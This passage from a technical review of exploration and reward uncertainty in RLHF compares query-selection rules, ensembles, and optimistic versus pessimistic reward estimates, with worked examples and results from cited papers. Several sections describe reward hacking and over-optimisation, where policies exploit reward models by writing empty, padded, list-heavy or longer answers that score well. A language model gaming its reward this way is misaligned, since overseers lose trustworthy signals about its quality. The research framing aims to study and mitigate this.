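A rule that picked the comparison with a predicted preference closest to 50% would choose poorly here. All three members give a 55% probability that a person prefers "Positive.", so the answer is hard to predict but would teach the reward model little. Statisticians call this kind of unpredictability aleatoric uncertainty. The variance rule selects for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks with more comparisons.

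The rule also avoids comparisons whose outcome the members all predict confidently. Suppose they estimate the reward difference between two answers as 4, 6 and 8. These estimates are as spread out as those for "Positive." and "Neutral.", which are 2, 0.1 and −2. But the predicted preferences are all above 98%, and their variance is about 1,600 times smaller than for that pair.

For this prompt, Asghari and colleagues found that the real ensemble varied most on "positive" against "Neutral." and least on the two positive answers. They computed this before training on any comparisons, when the members could differ only in their random weights. At that stage, the rule mostly picks responses with very different embeddings. The members' disagreement begins to reflect what people have and haven't judged only as labels arrive.

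### How many parameters do the heads add?

A head with two hidden layers of width $h$, reading an embedding of width $d$, has

$$dh+h^2+3h+1$$

parameters, including biases. Asghari and colleagues give the hidden widths but not $d$. If $d$ is 3,584, as in the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the counts are:

| Component | Hidden width | Parameters in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ordinary head | 1,024 | 4.7 million | 5 million |
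| 100 trainable networks | 1,024 | 4.7 million | 472 million |
| 100 fixed networks | 256 | 1.0 million | 98 million |
| All heads | | | 575 million |

This is 6.4% of 9 billion, but the paper reports an increase of well under 5%. Without the fixed networks, the increase is still 5.3%. With the stated layer widths, the total falls below 5% only if the embedding is narrower than about 2,600, so either the model or the heads must differ from this description.

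The discrepancy has little practical importance. In 16-bit precision, 575 million weights take up about 1.2 GB, compared with 18 GB for the backbone.

### What produced the tenfold saving?

The experiment used 200,000 different training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science. The judge was a reward model trained on real human feedback and based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model than the policy. For each pair of responses, it scored both and chose one at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model.

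The researchers compared four algorithms:

- **Offline** training collects all its labels on pairs from the starting model, fits a reward model and then trains the policy.
- **Periodic** training collects labels in blocks of 25,600. After each block, it retrains both models from their starting weights on all the data so far and uses the new policy to generate the next block.
- **Online** training updates both models after every 64 labels and compares two of the 16 responses at random.
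- **Information-directed exploration** is online training with the variance rule.

All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and information-directed exploration did best.

The comparison between the last two algorithms comes closest to isolating the effect of uncertainty. Both update the models in nearly the same way, although information-directed exploration gives the ordinary head two hidden layers, while online training uses a linear head. The researchers found that a larger head didn't improve the other algorithms, so this difference probably matters little. They conclude that online updating and uncertainty each bring enormous gains. However, they show the separate gains only as curves and don't state how many labels the variance rule saves compared with choosing pairs at random.

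The tenfold figure therefore compares the full method with offline training, which has other disadvantages. For every label, the offline policy learns from one pair in both orders, while the online policies learn from four pairs in both orders, most of them chosen for their extreme predicted rewards. The offline update also lacks the nudge. An offline pipeline with some of these improvements might need fewer than 200,000 labels, although the researchers tuned each algorithm separately.

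The saving in labels doesn't seem to require generating more responses overall. As described, the new method generates 32 responses per label, or 640,000 for 20,000 labels. Offline training generates four per label, or 800,000 for 200,000 labels.

They also tried online training without a reward model, updating the policy directly from the comparisons. This did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than their online algorithm. Training without a reward model, as the methods in the previous section do, may therefore require more labels.

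### How far can the result be trusted?

The same simulated judge provided the training labels and the final scores. The evaluation used 1,000 new prompts, so the policy couldn't score well by memorising answers, but it could by learning the judge's quirks. A method that learns faster from the judge would also learn those quirks faster.

Lee and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example of this problem in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model against a 7-billion-parameter reward model for safety. After 500 steps, all 16 responses they sampled were empty, yet the same reward model scored the trained policy higher than its starting point more than 70% of the time.

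The policy that Asghari and colleagues trained did not collapse like this. In one published example, it correctly calculates that a person walked 50 km, while the offline policy gets 33.33 km and concludes that none of the listed options is right. But they deliberately chose simple and extreme examples, so these don't show how the two policies differ on ordinary prompts.

The judge also suits the method because its choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as the reward model assumes, whereas human choices may not.

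Other groups can't easily check the result. The prompts come from an internal collection, and the researchers say they don't aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce the work.

The paper's most striking number, a 1,000-fold saving, is a projection. The researchers fitted the win rate after $n$ labels with the curve

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where $a$ is the number of labels at which the win rate is 50%, and $b$ determines how quickly the remaining gap to 100% closes. Extending the curves, they expect 1 million labels with their method to match 1 billion labels with offline training. The offline experiments stopped at 200,000, so this assumes that the offline curve keeps its shape over a further 5,000-fold increase in data.

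The projection is also sensitive to the exponents. A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a 1,000-fold saving at 1 million imply that $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If $b$ were 1.8 times as large, the projected saving at 1 million labels would be about 230-fold.

### Only the policy's own responses

This method uses uncertainty to help select which responses go to the judge, but, unlike RUNE's bonus, it doesn't reward the policy for writing uncertain ones. The policy update uses only the ordinary head. The method is query selection from a pool that the current policy refills every round.

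A larger pool makes rare behaviour easier to find. Suppose a useful kind of answer appears once in 10,000 responses. Over 20,000 prompts, two responses per prompt would produce it about four times, and 16 would produce it about 32 times. If the ensemble members disagree about it, most of those 32 responses may reach the judge. But answers that need a token outside the five most probable never appear, however large the pool is.

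Selection can still change the pool indirectly, because a better reward model changes the policy, which then generates different responses. The backbone also keeps training on the comparisons, so the heads aren't limited to what the embedding represented at the start.

### Looking for the best response instead

Some of the same researchers had tested a nearly identical variance rule two years earlier, and another method beat it. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) kept the language model fixed and trained only a reward model, an ensemble of ten small heads. For each prompt, the language model wrote 100 responses, and one of several rules chose two of them for comparison. At test time, the system again wrote 100 responses and returned the one with the highest predicted reward.

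Double Thompson sampling performed best. Thompson sampling draws one of the reward functions that are still plausible and acts as if it were true. With an ensemble, that means picking a member at random and taking the response it scores highest. Double Thompson sampling does this twice and draws again if the two responses are the same. In the example above, members 1 and 2 choose "Positive." and member 3 chooses "Neutral.", so the rule always compares those two responses.

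The two rules choose different comparisons when some responses are clearly bad. Suppose the example also includes two rambling answers. All three members score both far below the short ones, but their estimates of the reward difference between the rambling answers are 3, 0 and −3. The predicted preferences are then 95%, 50% and 5%, with a variance of 0.137, so the variance rule compares the rambling answers. Double Thompson sampling never picks either, because no member ranks them first.

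This fits what Dwaracherla and colleagues observed. The variance rule did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Ordinary sampling needed 30,000 comparisons to reach a level that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many.

This is better evidence for selection than the tenfold figure from 2026, because the language model never changed, so online updating can't explain the gain. But the test suited the winning rule, double Thompson sampling. Picking the best of 100 responses requires accurate scores for the top few, and those are the responses this rule sends to the judge. The judge was again simulated, and it also scored the results.

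Every curve in the 2024 experiment eventually levelled off, which the researchers attribute to the reward model's limited capacity. The 1,000-fold projection uses a formula in which the win rate instead approaches 100% as labels accumulate.

Asghari and colleagues don't explain why they returned to the variance rule, and they report no comparison with Thompson sampling. They may have returned to it because their policy improves during training, so bad responses become rarer and the rule wastes fewer labels on them.

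*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines the two ideas while also training the policy. Its method, SEA, picks the first response by Thompson sampling and the second according to who is comparing them. Users of a live product should see two good responses, so SEA repeats the Thompson draw. Paid annotators can be shown a poor response without harm, so SEA picks the one whose comparison with the first has the greatest variance.

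SEA was tested on summarisation with policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At every size, passive online training beat offline training, and SEA beat passive online training while using two to five times fewer labels than it did. Updating online and choosing which comparisons to label therefore both helped.

Only part of that saving comes from selection, because SEA also trains the policy on preferences predicted by randomly chosen ensemble members. In a test with the smallest policy, selection alone improved on passive training, and adding the predicted preferences improved the result further.

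Liu and colleagues found that SEA's mixed rule produced the best trained policy, followed by the variance rule and then double Thompson sampling. But double Thompson sampling showed people the best responses during training, and the variance rule showed them the worst, so the best rule depends on whether the developer cares about the quality of those responses. The 2024 result that put double Thompson sampling far ahead doesn't seem to hold when the policy is learning too.

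They also ran XPO, the optimistic method from the previous section. It did slightly better than passive online training with the smallest policy but worse with the two larger ones.

### Other selection rules

Several methods choose comparisons for DPO. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) favor pairs with a large difference in implicit reward, where the policy is most confident about which response is better. They found that this selects many pairs that the policy confidently ranks wrong, and DPO learns most from those.

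This works only if the policy's confidence is often misplaced. The gradient of the DPO loss is weighted by the probability that the policy assigned to the wrong outcome. If the policy predicts a preference with 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time, the average weight is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.1. If it assigns 50% to each outcome, the weight is always 0.5. A well-calibrated policy would therefore learn more per label from pairs with predictions near 50%.

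Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, estimate uncertainty from gradients. For each pair, they calculate

$$\big\lVert\nabla\hat r(x,y_1)-\nabla\hat r(x,y_2)\big\rVert_{V^{-1}},$$

up to a constant, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward and $V$ summarises the pairs already labelled. This is the square root of the elliptical bonus described earlier, with gradients in place of hidden states, so it favours pairs that would change the model in a new direction.

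Two other methods focus on the reward model. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, track uncertainty over a few directions in the space of network weights and update it after each comparison with an extended Kalman filter. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) derives a selection rule with a guarantee on the number of labels that depends on the problem's difficulty. It reports consistent improvements over earlier rules in reward model accuracy and in picking the best of several responses.

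The broadest comparison is by Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They collected responses from 30 language models, used each of several rules to choose one pair per prompt, and had a large language model judge the pairs. The rules included random choice, a form of the variance rule and double Thompson sampling.

Two new rules did best overall. One draws two ensemble members and pairs the response that the first scores highest with the response that the second scores lowest. The other picks the pair whose quality gap could be largest, given the uncertainty estimates. With these rules, one-sixth of the data was sometimes enough to match or beat datasets built by fixed recipes.

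The best rules here select clear contrasts, which the variance rule tends to avoid. The candidates may explain the difference, since a pool from 30 models of very different sizes contains many large gaps in quality, while 16 responses from a single policy are more alike.

### When random pairs do as well

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested the variance rule on real human labels and found no benefit. They used the variance rule, Thompson sampling and a preference for close calls to select 4,096 comparisons each from a dataset of about 93,000 comparisons between summaries. Each selection was the highest-ranked of 16 comparisons drawn at random. Over five runs, none of the three rules produced 417-million-parameter reward models that were significantly more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

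They traced the failure to the uncertainty estimates. They used a model with known preferences as the judge and checked whether an ensemble disagreed more where its predictions were worse. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error. They suspect that the members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained language model. The fixed random networks that Asghari and colleagues use are meant to prevent this.

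As the results of *RewardUQ* suggest, starting from models already trained on preferences might also have helped.

Gleave and Irving also note that the rules in their test could choose only among existing pairs, and that newly generated pairs might have been more informative. Still, of the direct tests of the variance rule described here, theirs is the only one that used labels from people.

The more recent negative result comes from Oh and colleagues, who tested in online DPO a rule based on the one by Muldrew and colleagues. The rule first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The next table shows some of the results as win rates against the starting model, with standard deviations over three runs.

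| Task and policy | Judge | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5 ± 2.9% | 78.5 ± 5.2% |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1 ± 1.2% | 66.4 ± 1.0% |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork reward model | 60.9 ± 3.2% | 61.5 ± 1.7% |
| Following instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7 ± 0.1% | 49.0 ± 0.9% |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B | Small DeBERTa reward model | 78.9 ± 32.3% | 97.4 ± 0.4% |

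Selection did worse than random choice with the GPT-5 judges and made no meaningful difference with Skywork. Selection helped only in the last row, where it made runs more stable. Accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 12 percentage points with random pairs, because some runs collapsed, compared with 0.4 points with selected pairs.

Oh and colleagues argue that fresh responses from a capable policy are already informative, so random pairs are hard to improve on. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the rule by Muldrew and colleagues. The rule clearly saved labels with the smallest policy, but it performed about the same as passive online training at 6.9 billion parameters.

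Neither result is much evidence for or against the variance rule, because both come from a rule that uses no ensemble and favours pairs on which the policy is confident. SEA, which does use an ensemble, kept its advantage at 6.9 billion parameters.

Selection also made each round of labelling and training take 181 seconds instead of 9 on one GPU, which Oh and colleagues consider hard to justify. The extra time costs about 14 cents at the 3 dollars per GPU-hour assumed earlier. Saving even one human label per round could easily cover this cost, but this selection rule saved no labels in most of their experiments.

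## When should a language model avoid uncertain rewards instead of seeking them?

The methods described so far treat uncertainty about a reward as a reason to try a response or ask for feedback on it. Other methods use the same uncertainty estimates to lower the reward of uncertain responses, so that the policy avoids them. Which approach is better depends mostly on whether someone will judge the new responses before the policy learns any more from them.

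### One formula with two signs

RUNE adds a multiple of the reward models' disagreement to their mean prediction, and pessimistic methods subtract it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both rules from the KL-regularised objective. They treat the reward $r$ of a response as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ², and replace it with one of two effective rewards:

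$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big],\qquad \tilde r_{\text{pess}}=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The optimistic version gives more weight to high values of $r$. In the pessimistic version, a hypothetical opponent can shift the distribution of $r$ towards low values but incurs a penalty of β times the KL divergence. If $r$ is normally distributed, the optimistic formula simplifies to μ + σ²/(2β) and the pessimistic one to μ − σ²/(2β).

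Suppose a prompt asks how to remember a phone number, three reward models score two answers, and β = 1. The normal formulas give:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Variance | Optimistic reward | Pessimistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Repeat it aloud." | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| "Turn it into a story." | 2.0, 0.8, −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.28 | 0.32 |

The optimistic rule chooses the story and the pessimistic rule chooses repetition.

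The normal formula can make the penalty too large when β is small. At β = 0.1, it gives the story a reward of −4.0, far below the lowest of the three scores, while the exact formula gives −0.29. Hahami and colleagues, who report no experiments, still recommend the normal formula as a default because a small ensemble can't estimate the rest of the distribution well.

### Will anyone check the answer?

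Suppose the story is really worth either 2.0 or −0.4, with equal probability, and repetition is worth 1.0. The policy will answer the question 100 times.

- If it always suggests repetition, the total reward is 100.
- If it always suggests the story and nobody checks, the total averages 80.
- If it suggests the story ten times, people's comparisons settle which answer is better, and it then keeps the better one, the total averages 143.

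Seeking uncertain rewards helps only because new labels can correct the policy. Without new labels, the policy takes the same risk with no new information to correct it.

Optimising against a fixed reward model makes this worse, because the policy shifts towards responses that the reward model overrates. If 1,000 responses all have a true reward of 0, and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest predicted reward will average about 3.2, all of it error. Reward over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking, happens when the predicted reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. An uncertainty bonus would push the policy further towards overrated responses.

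### Ensembles as a penalty

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) tested whether ensembles prevent this. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human judge and measured the true reward. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the main experiments used ensembles of five reward models with 44 million parameters each. The members differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training data. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels.

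They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that the pessimistic formula approaches the mean or the lowest score as β becomes very large or very small. The variance penalty is the formula's version for normally distributed scores, with a freely chosen weight.

When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles achieved a higher final true reward than single reward models, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Two pessimistic rules, taking the ensemble's lowest score and penalising variance among its scores, prevented over-optimisation in both cases, but averaging the scores failed to do so with noisy labels. In PPO, the pessimistic rules also needed a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation completely. A single reward model needed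 a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

These results support pessimism, but not the exact penalty size the formula gives. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in PPO with noisy labels, whereas λ = 1/(2β) gives 50 when the KL weight β is 0.01. Hahami and colleagues allow the two weights to differ and suggest that tuning λ may compensate for poorly calibrated uncertainty.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary summaries, the 3-billion-parameter reward models were almost equally accurate, at 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But their scores differed on the outputs that optimisation produced, especially when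 the models came from different pretraining runs.

When the 3-billion-parameter models picked the best of several summaries, the results beat the starting policy's summaries this often:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with separate pretraining | 90% |

Both ensembles used the mean. Subtracting the standard deviation helped slightly with smaller models on this task, but the mean was usually the best option or close to it. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging different models rather than penalising disagreement. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. When PaLM 2 served as a separate judge, the policies trained with reinforcement learning showed more over-optimisation.

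Taking the lowest score also requires a common zero point, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't provide. If one member scores every response to a prompt 100 points higher than another, the lowest score never comes from the first member. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training term that keeps the sum of the two rewards in each pair close to zero.

Even pretraining the ensemble's members separately didn't remove the errors they all shared. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's answers were. In the summarisation task, the outputs doubled in length. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

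Neither a bonus nor a penalty for uncertainty helps when the reward models share an error. If all three reward models score a padded answer 2.0, the variance is zero, so the answer gets neither. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that epistemic neural networks, such as the one Asghari and colleagues use to select comparisons, may have the same weakness far from the training data. New comparisons of the policy's own responses can still correct the error, because if the policy writes many padded answers, the judge will see many of them.

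*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, a follow-up from 2024, found that three heads on a shared network reached about the same true reward as three separate models. The penalty can therefore require little extra compute, although heads that share features are more likely to make the same errors.

### Curiosity with the sign reversed

Recent work also turns novelty bonuses into penalties. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to reproduce a reward model's hidden states on a language model's ordinary responses. They then subtract the network's error, which is large for unusual responses, from the reward. CD-RLHF, by contrast, adds a similar prediction error to the reward to encourage variety.

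They tested this on reasoning problems with Llama-3.2-3B, choosing the best of up to 512 answers. Each entry gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of answers, then the accuracy with 512.

| Benchmark | Reward alone | Reward minus error | Lowest error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
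| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty clearly reduced over-optimisation. But on the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best, so the penalty helped mainly by favouring typical answers, not by correcting useful scores. In one published example, it ruled out a long, wrong answer that also broke the required format, so some of the gain may come from better formatting.

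The choice of representation mattered here too. On GSM8K, selecting by the small network's error alone gave 79.8% at 512 answers when that network learned to predict the reward model's hidden states, but 72.9% when it learned to predict the outputs of a random network.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reverses the elliptical bonus by penalising responses whose features point in directions that are rare among the fine-tuned model's responses.

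### Trusting an uncertain score less

A training algorithm can also reduce the influence of an uncertain reward without subtracting anything from it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for GRPO. In its example, four responses answer a request for a brief, practical tip. A padded response gets a reward of 20 and a good, short one gets 8. The four rewards average 9, so GRPO gives the padded response an advantage of 1.66 and the good one −0.15.

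Their reward model also predicts an interval for each score. The method converts the interval's width into a noise variance $\sigma_i^2$ and uses the advantage

$$\tilde A_i=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of its rewards minus the average noise variance. This reduces the influence of the padded response but leaves its score in the mean. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the padded response and 1 for the others, the padded response's advantage falls to 0.40, but the good response's advantage gets worse, from −0.15 to −0.22.

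Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that their method reduces reward hacking and improves alignment, but their reported experiments test only reward prediction. Their method predicted the ratings in three preference datasets better than any alternative they tried, when each method was scored on the half of the responses it was most certain about. The improvement was small on two of the datasets, but on PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains ratings of how harmful responses are, the squared error fell from 0.042 to 0.013. They leave a broader evaluation of policy training to future work.

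It may also be possible to neither seek nor avoid uncertain rewards. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that, under a KL penalty, using the best current reward estimate achieves the same rates as earlier optimistic and pessimistic algorithms. The proof relies on the penalty limiting how far the best policy's probabilities can move from the reference model's. With rewards between 0 and 1, however, the probabilities can still change by a factor of up to $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

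### Exploring with one policy and deploying another

Pessimism can get stuck in online learning. A policy that always recommends repetition never gives people the story to compare, so the uncertainty about the story never shrinks. PbPO, from Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, avoids this by collecting data with a second policy. Each round has four steps:

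1. The algorithm trains an "enhancer" policy to write responses that differ from those of the previous main policy in ways that past comparisons don't cover. It measures this with the elliptical bonus for the average difference in features and ignores the predicted reward.
2. The enhancer and the previous main policy each write a response, and a judge compares the two.
3. The algorithm forms a confidence set $\mathcal R$, which contains every reward model that fits the comparisons almost as well as the best one.
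4. The new main policy maximises its improvement over the previous one, $\pi_{\text{prev}}$, under the least favourable reward model in the set:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\big\{J(\pi,r)-J(\pi_{\text{prev}},r)\big\}.$$

Here $J(\pi,r)$ is the average reward of policy π under reward model $r$. Jia calls the last step "reward-aware exploration", but taking the minimum makes it pessimistic.

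Suppose the previous policy recommends repetition and the three reward models in the first table form the confidence set. They estimate the story's advantage as 0.8, −0.2 and −1.2. The worst case is −1.2, so the main policy keeps recommending repetition while the enhancer writes the story. If people then prefer the story often enough to rule out the last two models, the worst case becomes 0.8 and the main policy switches to the story.

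In practice, PbPO can't check every reward model in the set, so it alternates between improving the policy and training one reward model to fit the comparisons while keeping the policy's estimated improvement small. This reward model is a linear layer on a frozen network, so it can't detect differences that the network doesn't represent.

Jia proves that the total shortfall after $K$ comparisons grows as $\kappa d\sqrt K$, where $d$ is the number of features, and calls this nearly optimal. But $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the range of rewards, as in XPO's bound, from about 5 if rewards differ by at most 1 to about 405 if they differ by up to 6.

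In the experiments, GPT-4 judged 32 pairs per round for 300 rounds, or 9,600 pairs in total. The next table gives average accuracy on five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks:

| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.4% | 63.6% |
| Online DPO | 50.8% | 67.2% |
| Online PPO | 49.9% | 67.6% |
| PbPO, one reward per response | 57.1% | 71.8% |
| PbPO, one reward per token | 57.6% | 72.4% |

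The gains over the online baselines are large, but the benchmarks measure correct answers rather than human preferences. The models are also old. Like Yu and colleagues' experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, these results provide little evidence about pessimism in the largest current models.

Of the language-model studies discussed here, Jia's comes closest to testing separate policies for data collection and deployment. Removing the enhancer, so that both responses in each pair came from the previous main policy, lowered final accuracy on all four benchmarks. Replacing the pessimistic update with ordinary reward learning and policy training lowered accuracy more.

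This comparison is between a separate exploring policy and no deliberate exploration. It doesn't include a single policy that developers use for both exploration and deployment, as in XPO, so the benefit may come from exploration rather than from separation. Separation does mean that users never see the explorer's poor answers, but training a second policy with 7 billion parameters needs about 84 GB more memory, by the earlier count, unless developers use adapters.

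### When people are uncertain too

An uncertain reward is worth exploring only if people can give useful feedback on it. Coste and colleagues say that human annotators typically agree 60–75% of the time. When they flipped 25% of the labels, disagreement within the reward model ensemble started much higher than with clean labels. High disagreement can therefore come from noisy labels as well as from a lack of data.

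Noise also makes each label less informative. In an earlier example, about 15 comparisons were enough to detect a 73% preference. Randomly flipping 25% of the labels lowers the observed preference to about 62%, so detecting it takes about 71 comparisons. If people can't judge the pair and guess instead, no number of comparisons will reveal which answer is better.

A policy that explores deliberately may produce many pairs of responses that annotators can't compare reliably, such as two unfamiliar proofs that few of them can follow. An exploration bonus should therefore count only the uncertainty that new labels can reduce. A penalty can reasonably also count the uncertainty that remains, because a reward based on unreliable judgements is risky even when there are many of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) follows this approach. It estimates the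 reward model's uncertainty and the inconsistency of preferences separately, and uses both to lower the reward's influence.

Pan and colleagues' intervals describe the spread of ratings, so their width doesn't reliably show whether a response is unfamiliar to the network. An interval may be wide because raters disagree about a familiar kind of response. It may also be narrow for a strange response if the network extrapolates a small spread from its training data. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration may fail when the policy moves far from that data.

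Better labels could help separate the two. Hahami and colleagues point out that a standard comparison records a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same way, and suggest also recording the judge's confidence. Developers could also ask several people about the same pair. If the reward models disagree but the people agree, more comparisons of that kind should help. If the people are evenly split, developers may learn more from a different pair.

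## Does a pretrained model need deliberate exploration?

A pretrained language model already writes good answers to many prompts, whereas a robot policy with random weights can't do anything useful. Ordinary sampling may therefore supply all the variety that preference learning needs. This depends on how often the model writes the responses people would prefer, and on whether a response it almost never writes is worth finding.

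### How many samples does a rare response take?

Suppose a model writes a good response to a prompt with probability $p$. The chance of getting at least one in $n$ independent samples is $1-(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 95% gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

The costs below assume 500 tokens per response, 1,500 tokens per second and 3 dollars per GPU-hour, as in the earlier cost example.

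| Probability of a good response | Samples needed | GPU time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | About 300 | 100 seconds | 8 cents |
| $10^{-9}$ | About 3 billion | 278,000 hours | 830,000 dollars |

These figures are for a single prompt, and somebody still has to recognise the good response. People can't read 3 billion texts, so a reward model would have to shortlist candidates. With so many responses, it could easily overrate thousands and rank them above the good one.

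The case for ordinary sampling is that $p$ is rarely so small, because it is the total probability of all acceptable responses, not of one exact text. A model might explain the tides correctly nine times out of ten even though each exact wording has a probability below $10^{-50}$.

Coverage can therefore look very poor when it is measured over exact texts. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports an average KL divergence of 456.4 between two Gemma models with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters. It also cites an RLHF run in which the average probability ratio between the trained and starting policies exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, and concludes that a fixed dataset is unlikely to provide good coverage.

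But the smaller Gemma model doesn't need the larger one's wording to give an equally good answer. The coverage coefficient in Ye and colleagues' theorem compares errors in predicted preferences, not probabilities of texts, so it could be far smaller than these ratios suggest.

Rare behaviour is also easier to find if it is useful for many prompts, because each prompt gives another chance to see it. A reward model might then learn from a few examples. But other prompts don't make it easier to find the key idea in a proof of one particular theorem.

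### How each round can improve the next

The probability $p$ can also rise during training. Kim and colleagues analyse online DPO without an exploration bonus. They argue that each batch of comparisons moves the policy closer to the best one, and that the updated policy then generates more informative comparisons for the next batch.

They assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and that the judge reports them faithfully. They also assume that the best policy has the form

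$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta^\top\phi(x,y)},$$

where the features $\phi$ are fixed and training changes only the weights θ. Finally, the best policy's responses must vary in every feature direction, since comparisons reveal nothing about a direction in which the responses never differ.

Let $r_k$ be a bound on the distance between the policy's weights and the best ones after $k$ rounds. Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage coefficient of any policy within distance $r$ of the best one. This coefficient compares how much the features vary under the two policies, so it ignores differences in wording that the features don't capture. With $n$ comparisons per round, the bound shrinks roughly as

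$$r_{k+1}^2=\frac{A}{n}\,C(r_k),$$

where $A$ collects the remaining factors. In the worst case, $C(r)$ can be as large as about $e^{2r}$. The next table uses that value, with a starting distance of 4 and $A/n=0.003$.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2,981 | 2.99 |
| 2 | 2.99 | 396 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 8.8 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 1.4 | 0.06 |

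If the starting policy had generated all four batches, the same formula would give a distance of 1.50. But the argument would fail if the batch size were halved, because the first round's bound would be 4.23, worse than the starting distance. The batch must be large enough for the first round to make progress despite poor coverage.

Kim and colleagues prove that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, offline learning needs at least $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case to get within a distance ε, where $C$ is the coefficient at the start. Online DPO needs only the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ is the starting distance. With $C$ = 1 million, $R$ = 7 and ε = 0.1, these bounds give 100 million comparisons offline and about 4 million online.

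The starting coefficient $C$ appears in both results. If the starting policy almost never writes anything informative, online training has to wait until it does, as offline training would. The theorem explains why online learning speeds up once it has started, but online learning still needs initial coverage.

The constants are also too large to predict real batch sizes. $A$ grows at least with the square of the number of features. Llama-3-8B's last layer has a width of 4,096, and with that many features the square is about 17 million. The published bound multiplies this by 52 and several other factors. Experiments work with tens of thousands of prompts, so the problems they test must be much easier than the worst case.

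The analysis still suggests how to allocate labels across training. Kim and colleagues recommend larger batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the policy needs precise feedback.

The paper that makes the strongest case for passive exploration also proves that deliberately designed data could remove the dependence on starting coverage. Two rounds are enough if half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution chosen to vary the features as informatively as possible. However, computing that distribution is impossible for text because it requires the features of every possible response to every prompt.

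### Offline, online and exploratory training compared

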